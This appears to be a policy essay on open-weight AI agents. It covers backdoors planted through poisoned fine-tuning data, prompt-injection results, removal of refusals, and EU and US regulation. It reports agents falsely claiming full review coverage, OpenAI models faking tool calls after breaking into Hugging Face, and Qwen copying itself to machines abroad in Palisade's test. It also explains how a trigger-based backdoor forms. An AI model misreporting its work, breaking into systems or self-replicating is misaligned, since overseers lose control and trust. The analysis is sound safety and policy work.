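| Model | Host | Opened every file | Falsely claimed full coverage | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Baidu | 14 runs | 23 runs | 61% |
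| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Novita | 19 runs | 19 runs | 42% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | 19 runs | 25 runs | 42% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Novita | 24 runs | 17 runs | 38% |

With so few runs, the differences in false claims could easily be due to chance. The gap in missed defects for DeepSeek is harder to attribute to chance because it is based on about 150 checks per host. However, checks within one run are not independent. The study does not establish what the hosts did differently.

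A builder can catch this kind of failure without the model's weights. The harness already records which files the agent opened, so it can compare that list with the agent's report before the user sees it.

### Hidden flaws in downloaded weights

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular name. An attacker can create one by fine-tuning a model on examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour, and can then publish the altered weights. A booking agent with a backdoor might work normally until a page mentions a certain ticket seller, and then always choose that seller's fare.

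The attacker can also publish poisoned training data and let someone else do the fine-tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that such data can look harmless until a developer mixes it with clean data.

Researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not.

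This works partly because both models started from the same weights, so the numbers could carry faint traces of the first model's behavior. But the researchers found a similar effect with data that no model had written. Training Qwen on 600 examples in which replies to Michael used obsolete bird names made it respond like someone from the 19th century about 8% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 examples in which replies to other users used current bird names raised this to 72%.

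A simplified version of their explanation treats the behaviour as a sum:

strength of behaviour = a × (task present) + b × (trigger present)

"Present" counts as 1 and "absent" as 0. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so any a and b that sum to 1 fit these examples. Clarke and colleagues argue that training then tends to tie the behaviour to the task, making a large and b small. A request from Michael for a short story involves no number task, so the model answers in English. The clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which pushes a towards 0. b then has to rise towards 1 to fit the poisoned examples, so the name alone triggers the behaviour.

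The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tests under a special prompt. Training on them alone left the rate of harmful or hostile answers under that prompt at about 7%, close to the untrained model's rate. Training on a mixture of 20% poisoned and 80% clean examples raised the rate to 16% under the special prompt, but did not raise it under a normal one. These experiments used small models, so the rates may not hold for the much larger ones behind most agents.

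Training a test model on a dataset can therefore fail to reveal a backdoor. A rail company might test a downloaded dataset by itself, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by training on it together with the company's own clean booking data. Developers of closed models face the same problem with the data they buy or collect.

Testing the finished model can also miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model can behave normally on every prompt without the trigger. In the cheating experiment, a prompt that only resembled the trigger brought out some of the bad behaviour, so testers may not always need to guess the trigger exactly. Clarke and colleagues did not measure how well any method finds a backdoor in finished weights. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original shows which weights changed, but not how those changes affect the model's behaviour.

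### What access to the weights allows

Someone who runs an open-weight model can keep its full reasoning text, which closed services usually withhold. Alisch and colleagues found that the emotions and traits expressed in their simulated agents' reasoning predicted behaviour hours later, such as how many posts an agent would write. Reasoning might also show signs of a hijacking that are missing from the final answer, but Dziemian and colleagues leave that question open. Inserting fake reasoning was the most effective of the attack strategies they ranked, so an attacker may have written the text that a monitor reads.

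The weights also let researchers read a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. A probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score for a quality such as affection. Alisch and colleagues used probes on the first two hours of contact between pairs of agents. Each hour, a pair in contact had about a 4.2% chance of entering a lasting relationship. The chance was about 5.2% (1.24 times as high) for pairs whose emotions were both similar and unusually strong.

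This gain is modest and did not appear in the simulation with Llama 4 Scout. The probe scores also predicted relationships no better than a count of how much the pair talked, which needs no access to activations. A probe can find a real pattern inside a model without explaining what causes the behaviour.

Builders can also test a saved agent offline. Alisch and colleagues copied agents at set times and questioned the copies, so the questions could not affect the running simulation. When they gave one agent another's memories, its answers moved about 60% of the way towards the other agent's. A closed model would allow a similar swap, since the memories are text, but the provider could change the model between tests. Running the weights privately also keeps the test secret from the developer, as when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without sending any of the attacks to Z.ai.

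Finally, a builder can try to repair a fault by fine-tuning. Meta trained SecAlign-70B to resist prompt injection, but attackers still hijacked it in the competition, and Dziemian and colleagues include it among the generally weaker open-weight models. The competition did not test the model without this training, so its results don't show how much the training helped.

Even a developer with complete access can struggle to repair a fault. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, to try to reduce the kind of false claims its o3 model had made. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Clarke and colleagues had the weights and every training example, yet found the backdoor by asking questions that contained the trigger.

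### What closed developers and their guests can inspect

The developer of a closed model can do everything described above with that model. It also has the training data, which most open-weight releases leave out, and records of how customers' agents behave. Anthropic and OpenAI look for false claims of success and discuss them in their safety reports. The competition's organisers also gave each participating company the attacks that had worked on its models. The public received only 95 attacks, all against Qwen.

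Outsiders can get closer access to closed models by invitation. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview that ordinary customers cannot get. These had the service's filters disabled but kept the refusals learned in training. Smyth and colleagues report that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96.

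Nobody could have found those faked calls by prompting OpenAI's endpoint, and a copy of the weights would not have supplied the transcripts either. But OpenAI decides whom to invite and what to show them. Anyone with the hardware can test an open-weight model without permission and publish the result, and others can check it on the same weights.

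## Rules for developers, hosts and users of open-weight agents

Nobody needs the developer's permission to run an open-weight agent. The provider of a closed model trains it, serves it and can cut off a customer who misuses it, so a regulator knows whom to contact. With open weights, several parties may divide this work, and the one that trained the model may know nothing about the others.

### One agent and five parties

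Suppose a laboratory in Beijing publishes a model's weights. A firm in Warsaw fine-tunes the model on recorded bookings, and a host in Paris runs the fine-tuned version. A travel company in Berlin builds a harness around it and offers it to the public as a train-booking agent, and a customer asks it for a ticket. The table shows what each party can do about harm and its main duty under the EU's AI Act.

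| Party | Prevent harm | Detect harm | Stop harm | Main EU duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Choose the training data and decide whether to publish | Test before release, then rely on others' reports | Take down its own copies | Copyright policy and training summary; safety duties for the most capable models |
| Fine-tuner | Keep or remove the refusals | Test the new version | Take down the new version | Usually none for the model |
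| Host | Check customers and filter requests | Monitor traffic | Close accounts | Usually none for the model |
| Travel company | Limit the harness and require approval for payments | Read the trajectories | Switch the agent off | Tell people they are dealing with an AI; much more for high-risk uses |
| Customer | Choose the task and refuse approval | Check the ticket | End the run | None for personal use |

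The travel company can best handle an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong ticket, because it controls the harness and sees every step. Deliberate misuse is harder to handle because one person with a private machine can be the fine-tuner, host, operator and user at once.

A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China gives the example of an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran the model privately, neither DeepSeek nor the tool's author could have stopped the attack. Happe and colleagues add that an agent's choices are hard to explain even afterwards, which makes it harder to assign blame.

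### What the EU exempts

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 53*, the provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation for regulators and builders, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

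Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to write the documentation or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because the weights reveal little about the data used to train them.

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) interpret "free and open-source" strictly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and pass on the model without paying. A licence fails if it bars commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Moonshot's K3 licence would probably fail because of its $20 million revenue threshold. A developer may sell hosting or support alongside the free weights, and may include proportionate safety restrictions. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

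#### Models with systemic risk

A developer loses the exemption if its model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Many open-weight models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so even a very large one can stay under the training-compute threshold. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations. The Commission can still designate such a model if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

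The Allen Institute's largest OLMo 3 model is further below the threshold. Training it took up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, which comes to about 2 × 10^24 operations if each GPU performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Some of these duties fit open-weight models badly. Protection from theft serves no purpose once anyone can download the weights for free, and developers can't track incidents on machines they have no access to.

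A provider can argue that its model does not belong in this class, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude it. This makes sense especially for open-weight models, because users can train the safeguards away.

#### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Warsaw firm becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

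If the firm trains on 5,000 bookings of 40 calls each, with 20,000 tokens per call, it uses 4 billion tokens. If the original developer used 15 trillion, the firm would need more than 5 trillion to exceed the threshold, over 1,250 times as many as it used. When a fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

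The one-third test protects ordinary builders, but it would also miss people who remove safeguards. Volkov, for example, removed Llama 3's refusals in half an hour, using less than a millionth of the computing that trained the model. Such a change could greatly increase the risk. The Commission calls the test "indicative" and may revise it, so it has some room to act.

### What a recall can do about copied weights

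Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 of the EU AI Act also lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

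The provider of a closed model can obey a recall by switching off its endpoint, which stops every agent that uses it. A developer of open weights can take down its own downloads and stop serving the model, but the copies in Warsaw, Paris and Berlin would still work. Article 93 applies to providers, so it gives the Commission no direct power over people who merely hold a copy. National authorities could act against the travel company if the agent itself broke the rules for AI systems.

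A recall would therefore mainly slow new downloads and discourage businesses that worry about their reputation. It would do little to stop a criminal who already had the file.

Developers can also use the licence to exclude the EU from the start. If the licence clearly does so and the travel company uses the model there anyway, the Commission treats the travel company as the model's provider, with all of a provider's duties.

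### Rules for the finished agent

The travel company's own duties come mostly from the Act's rules for systems. Since August 2026, chatbots and similar systems have had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The company probably has few other duties for a booking agent. An agent used in border control would count as high-risk and need risk management, logs and human oversight, but those rules start only in December 2027, or in August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

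Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four open-source exemptions, including one for complete systems. Someone who publishes a whole booking agent under an open-source licence is exempt unless the agent is high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces this exemption and another for people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The travel company's customer therefore has no duties as a user under the Act, though criminal law still applies.

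The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and changed which authorities supervise agents. The Commission's AI Office generally has sole supervision of an agent if the same corporate group made both the agent and its model. National authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would normally supervise an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, while German authorities would supervise the travel company's agent.

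The same regulation bans AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban shows how a law can divide responsibility for open weights. It covers systems intended to produce such images, and systems where they are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must withstand attempts to get round them that don't involve significant technical changes, which seems to excuse a developer whose users retrain the model. A provider that learns of misuse must correct it as far as is reasonable given how it released the system, and the preamble lists open-source release as a factor. People who remove the safeguards to make such images break the ban themselves.

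### State laws in the US

Three American states have laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so it covers published weights. These developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

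New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

These thresholds leave out many developers of open weights. On the estimate above, OLMo 3 used about a fiftieth of California's compute threshold. A young laboratory with modest revenue avoids the heaviest duties however capable its model is. California's law does not exempt foreign developers, but a state has little leverage over a laboratory with no staff or assets in the US. The laws also put few duties on the fine-tuner, the host or the travel company.

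### Washington's debate over Chinese models

In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported that the government did not need to restrict the release of model weights at that time. Fortune (2024) quotes the agency's head, Alan Davidson, on the importance of open systems.

By 2025 some officials wanted strict limits on Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a plan to let companies host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped both efforts.

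Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea of restricting Chinese open models. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open weights in general that month while accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology.

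The industry responded quickly. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in favour of open weights, signed by Meta, Microsoft and others (Fortune (2026)). Lawfare counts more than 230 companies and organisations among the signatories. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which also points out that most of the big signatories have business interests in open models. Microsoft and Google, for instance, sell access to them.

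Washington debated a blanket ban and declined it, as Mozilla concluded in September, but the White House reportedly still favoured bans on specific models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists other tools the government can still use, including the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that Americans need a licence to supply. By mid-October, the government had not added any developer to the list over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhou expected narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

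The Entity List would probably not have kept the weights out anyway. Z.ai, which the House committees call Zhipu, is already on the list, yet Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack, and CAISI tested the model on its own servers.

#### The case for restriction

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the best argument for restriction, which is that nobody can recall released weights, so a mistake in testing is permanent.

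The House Homeland Security Committee also makes an argument about dependence, comparing Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Developers can rename a model and build it into other products, so finding every copy would be harder than finding network equipment.

The comparison is weaker in another respect, because Beijing can't switch off a downloaded model or change how it behaves, and a builder can replace it with another open-weight model. The committees have better reason to worry about hidden behaviour, which ordinary tests may miss, and about future models and licences.

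Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argues that open weights discourage companies from investing in new frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes him as calling open weights "inherently decelerationist" for this reason, but argues that he misunderstands how markets create value. Ball's argument applies more strongly to laboratories that depend on subscription revenue than to companies such as Amazon that sell computing power.

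#### The case for openness

Tech Policy Press argues that open weights increase competition, since smaller businesses can adapt a model without asking its developer. An article in Just Security argues that they also support national independence. Most governments and universities will never be able to train a frontier model themselves, so if American companies stopped publishing weights, the rest of the world would turn to Chinese ones. Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. CAISI was able to find that GLM-5.2 was weaker than Z.ai's published scores suggested because it had a copy that Z.ai could neither alter nor withdraw.

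The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would work if an American company ran a Chinese model on its own servers, or if a start-up improved one and a European host served the result. Governments have had similar trouble regulating hacking tools. Happe and colleagues describe how export controls on intrusion software, introduced by a 2013 international agreement, also hindered researchers who shared security flaws across borders. After protests, the US declined to apply the original wording, and negotiators narrowed it.

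A ban on Chinese weights would mostly burden people who obey it. American companies would lose cheap models they can control, while attackers could still download the same files. Restrictions work better before a model's first release, but the US government can't order a laboratory in Beijing to keep its weights private. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, and the November rule on remote access already targets them.

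### China's policy on open releases

According to the House committees, China's State Council has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees also quote researchers at a state academy who describe cheap exports as a way to bind foreign users to Chinese technology, and report that state investors and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses.

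The order is good evidence that the government wants open releases. The researchers' paper is weaker evidence of its reasons, and the committees set out to make a case against Chinese models. A government can support open models both to win customers abroad and because its own companies benefit from sharing them.

The committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model, on 4 November. A Chinese restriction, like an American chip rule, would mainly affect future releases.

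### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first offers the model through its own endpoint, where it can watch for misuse. It then gives the weights to selected testers and finally publishes them. Z.ai and Moonshot have done short versions of this, with Z.ai holding back weights for two weeks and Moonshot for 12 days.

Under EU rules, a developer can check who downloads a model and keep the open-source exemption, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country. But the licence must also let every recipient pass the model on, so once one of them uploads a copy elsewhere, others can download it without going through the developer's check.

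The biggest weakness is that nobody can reverse the last stage. A few weeks of testing may reveal a flaw that many users would hit, but not one that a determined attacker takes months to find.

### Tests before release

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes safety tests for every model, open or closed, before and after it enters the US market. A model could lose access to the market if it failed tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else.

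Happe and colleagues suggest a stricter process for hacking research, modelled on the oversight of dangerous biological research. A review board would assess the most dangerous security models before publication. If a model could sabotage infrastructure, researchers would test it only in isolation.

Testers of open-weight models should also test them with their refusals removed and with the tools an attacker would give them, because a test of the model as released would mostly measure safeguards that an attacker can remove.

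Mandatory testing is weakest against developers abroad, who can publish models without taking the tests. The US could keep those models off American hosts, but people could still download them. Mandatory tests would therefore restrain American developers more than Chinese ones unless both governments adopted them. The Trump administration's early-access framework does not solve this problem. A policy expert described it to Axios as a way to cooperate before release, separate from the dispute over Chinese models.

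### Duties on hosts

Truth on the Market argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to prevent misuse. But the plan officials dropped in 2025 would have gone too far. No host can guarantee the security of weights it did not train, so most would presumably have stopped offering Chinese models. Hosts could more easily meet a duty to take reasonable precautions, with liability for ignoring clear signs of abuse.

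Such a duty achieves more for larger models. Kimi K3's weights fill about 20 H100 processors, so nearly everyone who wants to run it has to rent hardware. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself to machines in three other countries in Palisade's test, needs only about 13.5 GB for its weights at 4 bits per parameter. That fits on a single graphics card, so anyone who owns one can run the model without a host. Attackers who want a larger model can also look for a host in a country without these rules.

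### Identity and logs for agents

Websites could ask agents to identify themselves. The travel company would register a public key, and its harness would sign each request with the matching private key. A ticket site could then check the signature to see which company is responsible for the agent. This works equally well for open and closed models, because the harness produces the signature.

A criminal would leave the signature out. The site could refuse unsigned agents only if it could tell them from people, which is hard because a computer-use agent clicks and types in the same browser a person uses. Identity checks are therefore more useful for settling disputes with honest companies than for stopping attacks.

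Logs help with the same disputes. If the travel company keeps each trajectory, an investigator can see whether the model misread a fare, obeyed instructions hidden in an advert or bought a ticket the customer had approved. The AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, and lawmakers could extend the requirement to any agent that spends money.

Agent trajectories contain names, addresses and payment details, so keeping logs of them creates a privacy risk. The company that keeps the logs could also delete an embarrassing one. It could deposit a hash of each log with an outside body, which would expose later edits but not a log that was false from the start.

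### Incident reporting

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, which the Commission says include cyberattacks related to the model. California and New York also require developers to report incidents. These rules suit closed models because their providers see the traffic, whereas a developer of open weights may learn about an incident from the news.

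A rule for open-weight agents should cover hosts and the companies that operate agents, as well as developers. Each incident report could name the model, version, host and harness. If five companies reported the same strange purchases by agents running one model on different hosts, the weights would be a likely cause. If all five used the same host, investigators would check the host first.

The rule's weakest point is that it relies on companies to admit their failures and on criminals to leave evidence. Someone who attacks a bank with a private agent will not file a report, and the bank may never find out which model the agent used.
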